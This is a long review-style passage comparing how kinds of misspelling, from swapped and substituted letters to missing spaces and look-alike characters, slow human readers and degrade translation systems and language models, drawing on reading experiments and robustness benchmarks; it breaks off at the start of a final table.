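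The comparison between the two experiments may be unfair, because Rayner and colleagues altered about 40 percent of the words in their 2006 experiment and give no figure for Rayner and Kaiser's 1975 experiment. Suppose Rayner and Kaiser altered every word, and only altered words slow the reader. Dividing the 2006 delays of 12, 35 and 56 percent for exchanged letters by 0.4 then gives 31, 87 and 141 percent for a text with an exchange in every word. Dissimilar letters, with delays of 200 to 300 percent, would still slow the reader at least twice as much as an exchange in the same position. Similar-looking letters would slow the reader about three times as much as an exchange inside the word, but hardly more at the beginning or end. The missing figure therefore matters only for comparing similar-looking letters with exchanges at the beginning or end of a word.

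Man and colleagues' direct comparison of "chepaly" and "chegely" supports the same order, since the version with wrong letters took longer to read.

### Why a wrong letter costs more than a misplaced one

People have to identify a word's letters to read it, as Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) write in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*. In "probelm", all seven letters are right and only their order is wrong. In "prkylem", the reader must notice the error, work out that *k* and *y* do not belong, and think of replacements. Until then, the wrong letters count as evidence for some other word. This is worst at the beginning of a word. A reader who sees "fyoblem", for example, looks for a word that starts with *f*.

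The order of the inner letters is also largely redundant in English. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) alphabetized the inner letters of each of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. "Embedding", for example, became "ebddeimng". Only 1,372 words, about 0.12 percent, became identical to another word. A reader could therefore identify almost any English word from its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, in any order. A missing letter leaves more possibilities open. If the third letter of "mo_se" is unreadable, the word could be "mouse", "moose" or "Morse".

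The rest of the sentence usually helps the reader choose the word, but Rayner and colleagues point out that context isn't enough on its own. If readers could guess each damaged word from the words around it, it would hardly matter whether its letters were swapped with each other or replaced.

### Misspellings that people actually make

Few real misspellings are as bad as "prkylem". Belinkov and Bisk did not test readers in their translation study, but both later worked on a reading experiment, reported in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (Hahn, Bisk and colleagues, 2019). Sixteen native English speakers read 20 news articles with errors in either 10 or 50 percent of the words. Some versions had swapped neighbouring letters, as in "innocetn", and others had misspellings collected from real writers, as in "inocent". Of these natural errors, 36 percent were phonetic,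 17 percent were missing letters, 11 percent were swapped or repeated letters, 10.5 percent were keyboard slips and 8 percent were added letters.

Readers spent an average of 342 milliseconds on a word with an error and 307 on a word without one. They also looked directly at slightly more words in the texts with exchanged letters than in those with natural misspellings. Hahn and colleagues explain this by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected something is given what came before. "Inocent" looks like a possible English word, while "innocetn", which has two letters exchanged, ends in the rare sequence *tn*. A language model that predicted text one character at a time produced the same ranking of difficulty.

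Natural misspellings appear to be a little easier to read than exchanged letters, although random wrong letters are much harder. These results are compatible because a writer who is unsure of a spelling usually chooses letters that match the word's sound.

After each article, readers completed a statement about it by choosing one of four names. They were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a different group who had read the same articles without errors in an earlier experiment. This is good evidence that people can follow the main points of a text with many misspellings, but weaker evidence about details, because readers answered only one question per article of about 320 words. Hahn and colleagues did not analyse the kinds of natural error separately, so the experiment cannot show whether a missing letter is worse than an extra one.

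Words in the texts with 50 percent errors also took about 7 milliseconds longer on first reading than words in the texts with 10 percent. Even correctly spelled words took longer, because readers had fewer intact words on which to base their expectations.

### Look-alike characters

A replacement letter that looks like the original still gives the reader some of the original's information. *Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification* reviews experiments in which people saw a string of characters very briefly before a real word. They recognised "DOCUMENT" more easily after "docurnent" than after "docusnent", and "cable" more easily after "C4BLE" than after "C9BLE". This fits Rayner and Kaiser's finding that replacing letters with similar-looking ones slows reading less than replacing them with dissimilar ones.

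The same resemblance makes the error harder to notice. In *One more trip to Barcetona*, people who briefly saw misspelled city names were about 9.7 percent less accurate with names like "Barcetona", where *t* resembles the missing *l*, than with names like "Barcesona". That hardly matters for a famous city, but a reader who misses a wrong letter in an unfamiliar person's or drug's name may take the misspelling as correct.

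People can restore text even when many of its characters have been replaced with look-alikes. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) asked six native or near-native English speakers to write out the originals of altered sentences. One version only added accents and similar marks, as in "Ĉôffêê". Another used variants of the same letter, such as accented or Cyrillic forms. The third chose characters purely by appearance, which sometimes changed the letter itself, such as *h* to *b*.

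People restored 75 percent of the sentences perfectly when marks were added. They reproduced only 72.5 percent of unchanged sentences perfectly, because they made occasional copying mistakes. In the other two versions, people made more errors as the share of altered characters rose, and the version based purely on appearance was the hardest. Even with 80 percent of the characters altered, people restored at least 93 percent of all characters in every version.

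An error rate of 7 percent, spread evenly, would put at least one error in about 30 percent of five-letter words (1 − 0.93⁵). The errors may instead have been concentrated in a few words that people could not read at all, which would leave more words intact. Eger and colleagues measured how much people recovered, not how long it took, so their result does not contradict the doubled reading times in the 1975 experiment.

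In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) collected ratings on a much larger scale. They replaced letters in common English words with similar characters from more than 100 scripts and showed 150 online workers two altered versions of each word, but not the original. The workers chose the more legible version, or answered that both or neither were legible. Three people judged each pair in the final test set. All three agreed on 49 percent of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 44 percent.

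These ratings, published as a dataset called LEGIT, show that counting changed letters is a poor way to estimate legibility. A formula that used only the share of letters replaced and the similarity rank of the new characters correctly classified 68 percent of the altered words as legible or illegible. A model that processed images of the words classified 87 percent correctly.

However, the workers only said that they could read a word and did not have to write it down, so some may have misread it without realizing. They spent about two seconds on each pair, so their ratings capture a first impression. The words appeared without a sentence, and the study covers only replaced characters, not deleted, added or swapped ones. Seth and colleagues describe their ratings as a lower bound on legibility because context usually helps. That is reasonable as long as the altered word does not look like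 a different word.

The judges in Merkhofer and colleagues' study also preferred look-alike characters to most other edits, but they could see the correct sentence.

### Edits that researchers assume are readable

For several common edits, the claim that people can read the result is based on assumption rather than a test. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) compiled Zéroe, a catalogue of character changes for testing language software. They limited it to changes that people supposedly cope with, except for the full scramble, which they included for completeness. They tested software on all the changes but report no test with human readers. The table shows the support they offer for five of the changes, using their example sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless".

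| Edit | Result | Support for its readability |
|---|---|---|
| Inner letters scrambled | Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels | The 2006 study by Rayner and colleagues |
| Vowels removed | dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss | A study of how people repost messages on Twitter |
| Last letter removed | Adversaria attack are harmles | A chapter on language as a dynamical system |
| Words joined | Adversarial attacksare harmless | The ability to separate words, which infants acquire |
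| Symbols inserted | h}ar}m}less | Frequent use on social media |

The evidence in every row is weak. Rayner and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters and did not scramble whole words. Infants learn to separate words in speech, but that is weak evidence about reading print without spaces. Frequent use on social media is better evidence, since people would presumably stop writing in ways that nobody understood. But writers there know their readers and choose which words to alter, while a program alters words at random.

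### Missing letters and phonetic spellings

Removing vowels should do less harm than removing consonants, and one experiment gives this some support. In *The Relative Contribution of Consonants and Vowels to Word Identification during Reading*, Lee, Rayner and Pollatsek used a computer to delay one or two letters of a word when the reader's eyes reached it. A 30-millisecond delay slowed reading more for consonants than for vowels, while a 60-millisecond delay slowed it equally for both. The missing letters always appeared eventually, so the experiment does not show how well people read "prblm". Removing vowels can also make a word ambiguous, since "brd" could be "bird", "bread", "board", "beard" or "broad".

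Text messages are a more realistic test, but they mix several kinds of edit. In *Texting vs. txtng* (Kemp, 2010), 61 Australian students read messages aloud from a mobile phone. One message was spelled normally, and the other had about 70 percent of its words abbreviated, as in "Plz 4giv me if i dnt get bak in time". The students took nearly twice as long to read the abbreviated message. Fifty-three of them made at least one mistake in it, compared with 13 for the normal one. The average for the abbreviated message was about two and a half mistakes in roughly 40 words.

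Some of these mistakes had little to do with spelling. Six of the ten abbreviations that readers understood least were made from initials, like "brt" for "be right there", which readers have to learn beforehand. Missing letters also caused trouble, and at least two readers failed to understand "shl" ("shall") or "dnt" ("don't"). Four of the 13 students who read "l8", a well-known phonetic spelling, did not recognise it as "late". Students who frequently texted made fewer mistakes, but the abbreviations slowed them down as much as they slowed the other students.

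Familiar abbreviations slow readers very little when they appear one at a time. Ganushchak, Krott and colleagues (2013), in *Processing words and Short Message Service shortcuts in sentential contexts*, recorded students' eye movements as they read sentences such as "He left u a note". Readers looked at the abbreviation for 262 milliseconds before moving on and at the full word for 247, and they did not spend significantly longer on the abbreviation in total. The analysis left out the few abbreviations the students did not know.

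Ganushchak and colleagues contrast this with a Spanish experiment in which each sentence contained several abbreviations and the total time readers spent on each abbreviation more than doubled. The results probably differ because working out one strange spelling gives a reader little help with the next. In the Spanish experiment, phonetic abbreviations were harder than those that mainly left out letters.

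"Phonetic spelling" is too broad a category to rank. It includes "inocent", which keeps most of the letters and the usual links between letters and sounds, and barely slows anyone. It also includes "L8" for "late", which replaces three letters with a digit that the reader has to pronounce.

### Joined words, doubled letters and inserted symbols

The French experiment by Mirault and colleagues tested missing spaces and exchanged letters on the same sentences, so their effects can be compared safely. Thirty-two students read the sentences silently, and a separate group of 20 read them aloud, with four seconds for each.

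| Sentence | Silent reading time | Speed aloud, words per minute | Key words read aloud correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,875 ms | 157 | 99% |
| Letters exchanged in three words | 2,107 ms | 133 | 94% |
| No spaces | 3,198 ms | 103 | 85% |
| Both | 3,504 ms | 72 | 70% |

Removing the spaces slowed silent reading almost six times as much as exchanging the letters did. Exchanging the letters slowed it by 12 percent, as in the English study by Rayner and colleagues.

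The figures in the last column for sentences without spaces are low partly because Mirault and colleagues counted a word as wrong if the reader ran out of time before reaching it. With exchanged letters, the most common mistake was to pronounce the word exactly as written, so some of the readers who did this may have known the intended word. Still, even in normally spaced sentences, readers did not say the intended word for 6 percent of the words with exchanged letters, and questions about the general meaning of a text can easily miss these errors.

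Few people leave out every space. A typist who writes "attacksare" has joined only two words, which must hinder a reader much less than removing every space would. Missing spaces also matter less in some scripts. *Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese* says that removing all spaces slows reading in English by 30 to 50 percent, but cites a study in which adding spaces did not make Japanese readers faster.

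None of these experiments measures doubled letters or inserted symbols separately. Hahn and colleagues' natural errors include some repeated and added letters, which suggests that a few of them do not prevent understanding. A doubled letter, as in "probblem", should be among the mildest errors because it leaves every original letter in order. A symbol inside a word might be worse, because it separates letters that belong together and can look like punctuation. Both are predictions, and Rayner and Kaiser found that one kind of misspelling can hinder readers many times as much as another.

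### Errors that make another word

When an error produces another word, such as "slat" for "salt", "form" for "from" or "honey" for "money", only the context can reveal it. Reading speed is a misleading measure for such errors, because people may read the wrong word as quickly as the right one.

The legibility ratings have the same weakness. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters because a rater would consider "ban" perfectly legible without knowing that the original was "man". This made the ratings more consistent, but it excluded many short words whose misspellings are most likely to deceive a reader.

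Sperduti and Moreo counted how often exchanged letters could have this effect. They found 1,372 words that become identical to another word when the order of their inner letters is lost. These words form 681 groups, such as "there" and "three" or "except" and "expect". Although they are rare in the dictionary, they occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is one word in every 40 of the corpus. When the first and last letters lose their places too, 13,904 words become identical to another. These account for more than a third of all the words in the corpus, partly because they include very common words such as "who" and "how".

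Only some swaps turn one of these words into another. The risk is highest for four-letter words, because they have only two inner letters. A program that swaps inner letters in every word of four or more letters will always change "from" into "form" and "salt" into "slat".

Some words, such as "form" and "from", differ only in the order of their inner letters. To test how often context shows which is right, Sperduti and Moreo removed each such word from its sentence and had BERT, a language model from Google, choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly in 96.58 percent of about 2.55 million cases. At that rate, about one word in 1,200 would still be wrong if the inner letters of every word in a text were scrambled. BERT was right 99.7 percent of the time when the missing word was "form", but when it was "spectre", BERT chose "sceptre" in 61 percent of cases.

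This test measured BERT, not human readers, and BERT's task was easier than real reading in two ways. The rest of the sentence had no errors, and BERT was told that a word was missing and which words it could be. A reader who sees "casual" in "The study found a casual link" gets no such warning, and the sentence makes sense with either "casual" or "causal".

### Numbers, names and negation

Context helps least with numbers. Almost any string of digits is a possible number, so a wrong number rarely looks like an error. If "15 mg" becomes "51 mg", a dictionary can't reveal the mistake. Eger and colleagues found that numbers were especially hard for people to restore. In one of their examples, a sentence about 3,000 workers appeared with the number 3,080, and a careful reader would have copied the wrong number.

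People can repair a misspelled name they know, such as "Barcetona" for Barcelona, but they cannot tell whether an unknown "Mr Marin" should be "Mr Martin". BERT also had trouble with a name, choosing "enquire" over "Enrique" only 47.5 percent of the time when "enquire" was correct.

Changing one letter in a negation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "The drug is not safe" becomes "The drug is now safe" when *w* replaces *t*, and both sentences are correct English. Removing letters can have a similar effect, because "dnt" lacks the apostrophe and the vowel that make "don't" easy to recognise. Most of the experiments described here would not detect such damage. Rayner and colleagues altered only longer words, and Hahn and colleagues' questions asked for a name.

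### Ranking the edits

The table ranks the edits by how much they slowed reading, because speed is the most widely available measure. Edits without a rank have no comparable speed measurement.

| Rank | Edit | Cost to the reader | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dissimilar letters at the beginning (fyoblem) | Reading time × 4, comprehension fell | Speed, comprehension | Moderate: one old experiment, large effect |
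| 2 | Dissimilar letters inside or at the end (prkylem) | × 3, comprehension fell | Speed, comprehension | Moderate: same experiment |
| 3 | Similar letters at the beginning (qroblem) | × 2.5, comprehension fell | Speed, comprehension | Moderate: same experiment |
| 4 | Similar letters inside or at the end (pncblem) | × 2, comprehension fell only at the end | Speed, comprehension | Moderate: same experiment |
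| 5 | Abbreviations in most words (2 hlp u) | Nearly × 2, 2.5 mistakes per message | Speed, words read correctly | Good for the mixture, weak for any one edit |
| 6 | All spaces removed | × 1.7, 85% of key words correct | Speed, words read correctly | Good |
| 7 | Exchange at the beginning (rpoblem) | × 1.56 | Speed | Good |
| 8 | Exchange at the end (problme) | × 1.35 | Speed | Good |
| 9 | Exchange inside (probelm) | × 1.12 | Speed | Strong: same result in English and French |
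| 10 | Natural misspellings (inocent) | Slightly easier than exchanges, no clear loss of comprehension | Speed, comprehension | Moderate: 16 readers |
| 11 | One familiar abbreviation (u) | 15 ms on first reading | Speed | Moderate |
| – | Look-alike characters in sentences | At least 93% of characters restored | Letter recovery | Limited: six readers, no times |
| – | Look-alike characters in single words | From clear to illegible | Rating | Large study, but no check of what people read |
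| – | Another real word (now for not) | Possible change of meaning | None with readers | Weak: word counts and a language model |
| – | Doubled letters, inserted symbols, last letter removed | Unknown | None | None for the separate edits |

The safest comparisons are within a single experiment: similar against dissimilar letters, exchanges in different positions, and exchanges against missing spaces. Ranks 5 and 6 could easily change places. Kemp's students read aloud, while Mirault and colleagues timed silent reading, and the task affects the result. In the French study, removing the spaces multiplied reading time by 1.7 in silent reading but by only 1.5 in reading aloud.

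The share of altered words also differs, from one abbreviation in a sentence to 70 percent of a message, so the table does not show how much a single error affects a reader. Comparing a percentage of restored characters with a reading time or a rating is also unsafe, because a reader can restore every letter but do so slowly, and a rater can call a word perfectly legible while misreading it.

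## Whether the same changes hurt readers and translation systems

Wrong letters slow readers far more than misplaced ones do. Testing whether translation systems share this weakness requires damaging the same sentences in several ways and altering the same number of words each time. Belinkov and Bisk's edits altered different numbers of words, but Peters and Martins kept the number equal in a study first posted in 2024.

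### Four edits and four systems

Peters and Martins used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with professional translations in about 200 languages. They altered between 10 and 100 percent of the words in each text, using one of four edits at a time: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They then translated the texts with OPUS, NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5.

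The table shows the results for translation from English to French. The first column of numbers is the COMET score on clean text, out of 100. The other columns are COMET-slopes, which estimate how many points a system would lose if every word contained the edit.

| System | Clean score | Swap | Deletion | Doubling | Keyboard substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
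| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The four systems score within about one point of each other on clean text but differ far more on misspelled text. By these slopes, OPUS's score drops as much when one word in 16 contains a swap as GPT-3.5's does when every word contains one.

The experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded. Its architecture and training data are unknown, so the results show that a system of that time could translate heavily misspelled English, but not why it could.

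The gap is also wider on real posts than on clean text. On English Reddit posts translated into French, OPUS scored 77.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 81.3, a difference of 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 on clean FLORES-200 text. Misspellings can explain only part of the wider gap, because the posts contain few misspellings and a lot of slang.

### Comparing the order of the edits

OPUS loses almost the same amount to swaps and substitutions, while GPT-3.5 loses nearly twice as much to substitutions. Readers also find substitutions harder, so GPT-3.5 matches them more closely than OPUS does. The pattern is the same from English into German, Korean and Portuguese. Across all four directions, GPT-3.5 loses 1.8 to 2.1 times as much to substitutions as to swaps, and OPUS loses 1.01 to 1.04 times as much. All four directions start from the same English sentences, so they are not independent confirmations.

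One of the two edits may still be harder for OPUS than the other, despite the near tie. When most words are damaged, its translations are probably so poor that neither edit can lower the score much further.

In six of the eight translation directions, GPT-3.5's losses are smallest for doubled letters, then increase for swaps, deletions and substitutions, in that order. This ranking would make sense for readers too, because a doubled letter leaves all the original letters in order, a swap keeps them all but changes their order, a deletion removes one, and a substitution removes one and adds a wrong one. However, no experiment has separately measured how much doubled or deleted letters hurt readers, so only the difference between swaps and substitutions can be compared.

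Even there, only the ranking of the changes by harm can be compared between readers and translation systems. A tripled reading time and a loss of eight COMET points are different kinds of harm, and one can't be converted into the other.

The position of the edit could also have distorted the comparison. Peters and Martins describe a swap as two neighbouring characters changing places, and do not exclude the first and last letters, which readers rely on most. In a seven-letter word, one of the six possible swaps moves the first letter and one moves the last. Averaging the delays that Rayner and colleagues measured for each position gives 23 percent for a random swap, or 58 percent if every word contains one. The same average for a random dissimilar letter is 214 percent. Swaps at random positions are therefore harder for readers than the usual inner swaps, but much easier than substitutions.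 The substitution figure may be too high, though, because it comes from strings such as "prkylem", which have two wrong letters, while a keyboard slip replaces only one.

Short words further complicate the comparison. Rayner and colleagues left words of fewer than five letters intact, while Peters and Martins altered words of any length. A keyboard slip can turn "not" into "nor" or "hot", but swapping adjacent letters can only produce "nto" or "ont". Some of GPT-3.5's extra losses to substitutions may come from errors that form real words, which mislead readers instead of slowing them down. Swaps can be just as misleading, as when "on" becomes "no".

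### The Korean exception

From Korean to English, the order is reversed. GPT-3.5 loses 20.9 points to swaps and 16.3 to substitutions. OPUS and Tower also lose more to swaps, and only NLLB loses more to substitutions.

Korean spelling probably explains this. Korean letters combine into square blocks, one per syllable, and Peters and Martins split the blocks before making their edits, so that each letter matched one keystroke. The block 한 (*han*) consists of ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ. Swapping the last two letters and recombining all three gives ㅎ나, a stray consonant followed by a different syllable. Replacing ㄴ with its keyboard neighbour ㅇ gives 항 (*hang*), which is still one complete block with two correct letters.

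The effect on subword pieces supports this explanation. Peters and Martins used F1, where 100 means full agreement, to compare the pieces of clean Korean text with those of text with an error in every word.

| Edit to the Korean source | Pieces preserved, GPT-3.5 (F1) | GPT-3.5's COMET-slope |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 39.5 | −20.9 |
| Deletion | 52.3 | −17.8 |
| Keyboard substitution | 62.8 | −16.3 |
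| Doubling | 65.5 | −5.6 |

The fewer pieces an edit preserves, the more points GPT-3.5 loses. OPUS and Tower show the same pattern, but NLLB does not. Doubling preserves barely more pieces than substitution but does about a third as much damage, so the number of pieces preserved doesn't fully explain the losses.

Comparing Korean with English directly is less safe, because altering the same share of words does not damage both equally. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) notes that Korean words are short, so altering a given share of them changes far fewer characters than in English. This does not affect the comparison of swaps and substitutions within Korean, but the English reading experiments cannot show whether Korean readers would also find swaps harder.

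### The missing readers

Nobody has measured how well people read the misspelled sentences in Peters and Martins's study, which also has no human ratings of the translations. The ranking of changes by how much they hurt human readers comes from different sentences, with different positions and numbers of altered words, so its match with GPT-3.5 is suggestive at best.

An automatic score cannot replace a test of human understanding. When every English word had an error, the chrF between the damaged text and the original was 68.2 for doubling, 47.0 for deletion, 45.7 for keyboard substitution and 40.0 for swaps. Swapped text therefore scores as the most damaged, although readers and GPT-3.5 both handle swaps better than substitutions. Anyone using chrF to measure source similarity would conclude that swaps are a less fair test than substitutions.

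### Why newer systems cope better

Misspellings break words into more subword pieces, and Peters and Martins checked whether this affects some systems less than others. In clean English text, OPUS averages 1.25 pieces per word and GPT-3.5 averages 1.24. With a keyboard error in every word, the averages rise to 2.71 and 2.23. NLLB's average rises least, from 1.40 to 2.20, yet NLLB loses three times as many points as GPT-3.5 to the same errors. A system's ability to cope must therefore depend on how it processes the pieces as well as on how many there are.

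*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by giving language models correctly spelled school mathematics problems with every character fed in as a separate piece. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), solved 93.0 percent of the problems, compared with 95.6 percent when the text was split normally. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. Large models can evidently work from single letters, so the broken pieces are only a small part of the problem for them. Small models depend much more on familiar pieces.

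*The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) tested how well eight model variants could find passages in legal contracts, software discussions and mathematical texts when spaces were inserted inside words at 11 rates. The models did worst at intermediate rates and recovered when spaces separated all the letters. The proposed explanation is that models process nearly normal text word by word and heavily broken text letter by letter, and do badly in between. If so, damaging more of a text does not always harm a system's performance more, and a straight line such as COMET-slope would describe its losses poorly.

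Another approach is to avoid splitting the input into subword pieces. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) turned text into images and trained models to read them. Under character noise, these models' performance dropped substantially less than that of models that used subword pieces. A misspelled word usually still looks like the original, even when the two share no subword pieces. They also tested translation in 13 languages, but separately from the noise tests.

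### Size, languages and training

OPUS is by far the smallest of the four systems and the only one built for a single language pair. To test whether either difference explains its weakness, Peters and Martins ran extra systems on English-to-French swaps. M2M, which has 1.2 billion parameters and translates 100 languages, was hurt nearly as much as OPUS. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters held up about as well as the full version with 3.3 billion. M2M and the smaller NLLB are almost the same size and both cover many languages, so neither property can explain the difference between them.

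Size makes some difference within a model family. A version of NLLB with 600 million parameters did worse than the larger versions but better than M2M. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 study of 18 open language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With a typo rate of 10 percent, the smallest of Google's Gemma models lost 9.9 percent of its average score over several tasks, and the largest lost 3.7 percent. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 percent, and the middle one lost 8.2 percent. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but didn't make them more robust to typos. Adding worked examples to the prompt had the same result for Gemma and Qwen.

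This leaves training data as a plausible cause of the robustness. Text from the internet contains many misspellings, so a large enough training set will include several wrong spellings of many common words. Peters and Martins note that none of the open systems they tested used techniques designed to improve robustness, so the systems must have become robust some other way.

The translation directions offer indirect support. In the swap tests, Tower loses 17 to 19 points when it translates from English and 26 to 29 when it translates into English. NLLB loses similar amounts in both directions, 20 to 22 points from English and 18 to 23 into English. Tower builds on Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English, while NLLB was trained on translated texts in 202 languages. Tower seems to recover misspelled words best in the language it was trained on most. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that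 typos hurt translation from English less than translation into English. A typo rate of 10 percent reduced the Gemma models' performance by an average of 2.8 percent across tasks in French, but by 10.6 percent in Bengali and 11.9 percent in Russian.

Experiments that change the training are better evidence. Belinkov and Bisk's character-based system could translate fully scrambled French after training on such text. Sperduti and Moreo trained versions of BERT from scratch on normal and scrambled Wikipedia text, and scrambling reduced performance less than they had expected. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes training a very small language model on words split into varying pieces. The model's accuracy on questions with keyboard errors rose from 29 to 41 percent, but its accuracy on contractions fell from 59 to 41 percent. These percentages fit 12, 17 and 24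 correct answers out of 41, so chance could explain much of either change.

None of these experiments removed misspellings from the training data of a large translation system to see whether its robustness disappeared. Until someone does that, training data remains the best guess at why the systems that Peters and Martins tested were robust.

### How language models recover scrambled words

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three Llama models to see how they reconstruct a scrambled word. They chose 7,556 passages that each contained a word of at least ten letters, and scrambled between a quarter and all of that word's inner letters, for example turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". They also replaced surrounding words with blanks, in some cases all of them.

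At each layer of the model, they compared the vector for the intact word, *o*, with the vector for the last piece of the scrambled word, *s*:

similarity = (o · s) ÷ (|o| × |s|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, which Wei and colleagues interpret as full recovery of the meaning. The similarity was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing all the surrounding words made almost no difference.

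Wei and colleagues conclude that language models rely mainly on the form of a word, whereas people turn to context when the form is not enough. They tested no readers and took their claims about people from earlier literature. Their claim that people recognise words by overall shape is doubtful because it conflicts with the evidence that people identify letters.

Their experiment also limited how much context could help. Long English words can almost always be identified from their letters in any order, as Sperduti and Moreo's count shows. Llama models process text from left to right, so nothing after the scrambled word could affect the measurement, whereas a reader can look ahead and a translation system normally has the whole sentence before it starts translating. The results are therefore good evidence that models can recover long words from their letters, but they don't show how models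 handle "form" for "from", where context is essential.

### Fluent output from damaged input

Only NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English from French with swapped letters while their COMET scores fell. Peters and Martins judged fluency by perplexity, using OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Perplexity is low when the model predicts each next piece of a text well.

NLLB is more worrying than GPT-3.5 because its slope for these sentences is −20.8, compared with −5.9. A difference of 1.7 points is usually enough for human raters to prefer one system to another on clean text. NLLB's output can therefore become much less adequate while the English still reads smoothly.

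This is evidence of how intelligible the output is only if predictable text is also understandable. It usually is, but repetitive or empty text can be very predictable, and a correct translation about an unusual subject can have high perplexity. The measurement also covers only one translation direction and one kind of edit. Readers have not judged these translations, so it is not known how many are clear but false.

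*Lius* (2026) describes a translation model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. When a typo turned Indonesian *kemudian* ("then") into *emudian*, the model still produced *abis itu* ("after that"). When whole words were missing from the source, it sometimes added unrelated ones, such as *bini* ("wife"). Someone reading only the translation would have no reason to suspect that these words were not in the source.

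Misspellings can also cause mistakes in nearby words that are spelled correctly. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, models that read text from images had to copy passages with about 5 percent of the characters altered. They made more mistakes in the unaltered words around the misspellings, and models that tended to rewrite altered words were more prone to this. Nearby misspellings also slow human readers, but by about 7 milliseconds per word in Hahn and colleagues' measurements.

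Someone reading misspelled French can also see the errors and ask the writer about a doubtful word, but someone reading the fluent English translation gets no warning of them. The *Hy-MT3* report likewise notes that fluency rarely reveals errors of accuracy.

### Newer systems

More recent tests do not show that the problem has disappeared. Wali and Nisioi (2025), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, translated 997 sentences from Hausa, a major West African language, into English. Their noise, modelled on errors in Hausa tweets, was mainly missing spaces, with some extra spaces, wrong letters and other character errors. The table gives scores for BLEU and MetricX, a neural metric for which higher is better here.

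| System | BLEU, clean | BLEU, noisy | MetricX, clean | MetricX, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 24.5 | 0.812 | 0.689 |
| Google Translate | 42.0 | 33.1 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| NLLB | 36.5 | 26.9 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 13.6 | 7.9 | 0.500 | 0.382 |

GPT-5.1 is far newer than GPT-3.5, yet it lost 27 percent of its BLEU score, about the same share as NLLB. Measured by MetricX, GPT-5.1 lost 15 percent and NLLB lost 22 percent. Handling misspelled English well evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will do the same in a language with much less training text.

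An example from Wali and Nisioi shows why their claim that people easily resolve such errors needs testing. *Abincin ba shi da daɗi* means "the food is not delicious", but people commonly write it as *abincin bashi da daɗi*, which literally means "food bought on credit is delicious". The missing space removes the negation, and both versions are grammatical. A system that receives only the sentence may miss the intended meaning, which a Hausa speaker may know from the situation.

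Software that reads text from images introduces another kind of misspelling, since it can confuse characters or miss them. The Hunyuan team gave such text, in 23 languages, to several systems from 2026. A language model scored the translations against a list of requirements for each image. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 52.0 out of 100, and the largest Hy-MT3 model scored 45.7. These scores are low, but the team did not report translations of error-free versions of the same text, so it is unclear how much the recognition errors contributed.

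The changes that hurt readers most do not consistently hurt newer models most either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5 percent of clean mathematics problems, 70.6 percent with keyboard errors and 56.9 percent with swapped letters. Swaps did more harm, the reverse of GPT-3.5's result in translation. Both kinds of noise had the same severity setting, but they may not have damaged equally many words. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models become more like human readers as they improve.

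Zhuo and colleagues produced the most extreme mismatch between the effects on readers and on systems by using invisible characters. They inserted one or more after every visible character of a mathematics problem, as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The text still looks normal to a person. With one invisible character after each visible one, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6 to 57.5 percent, and with three it fell to 2.2 percent. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6 percent with three, down from 94.4. Nobody types such characters by accident, but the experiment shows that a change can ruin a system's performance without affecting readability.

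### Which studies included people

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring readers and models on the same material. Liu, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two older models questions and instructions with typos from Zhao and colleagues' program, at rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent. They also tested the models on text with grammar and word choice typical of learners of English. Typos and learner-style English together usually lowered scores more than either did alone.

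Two members of the research team independently rated 135 of the misspelled prompts. They judged whether the meaning and key information had survived, and rated readability as difficult, possible with effort or easy. A third settled disagreements. Most robustness tests lack this kind of check, but the raters compared each prompt with its clean version, which makes damaged text easier to understand. Each typo rate also mixed four kinds of edit, so the ratings can't be used to rank the edits by how much they hurt readers. The tasks did not include translation.

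| Study | What the systems did | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Martins | Translated misspelled text | Nothing |
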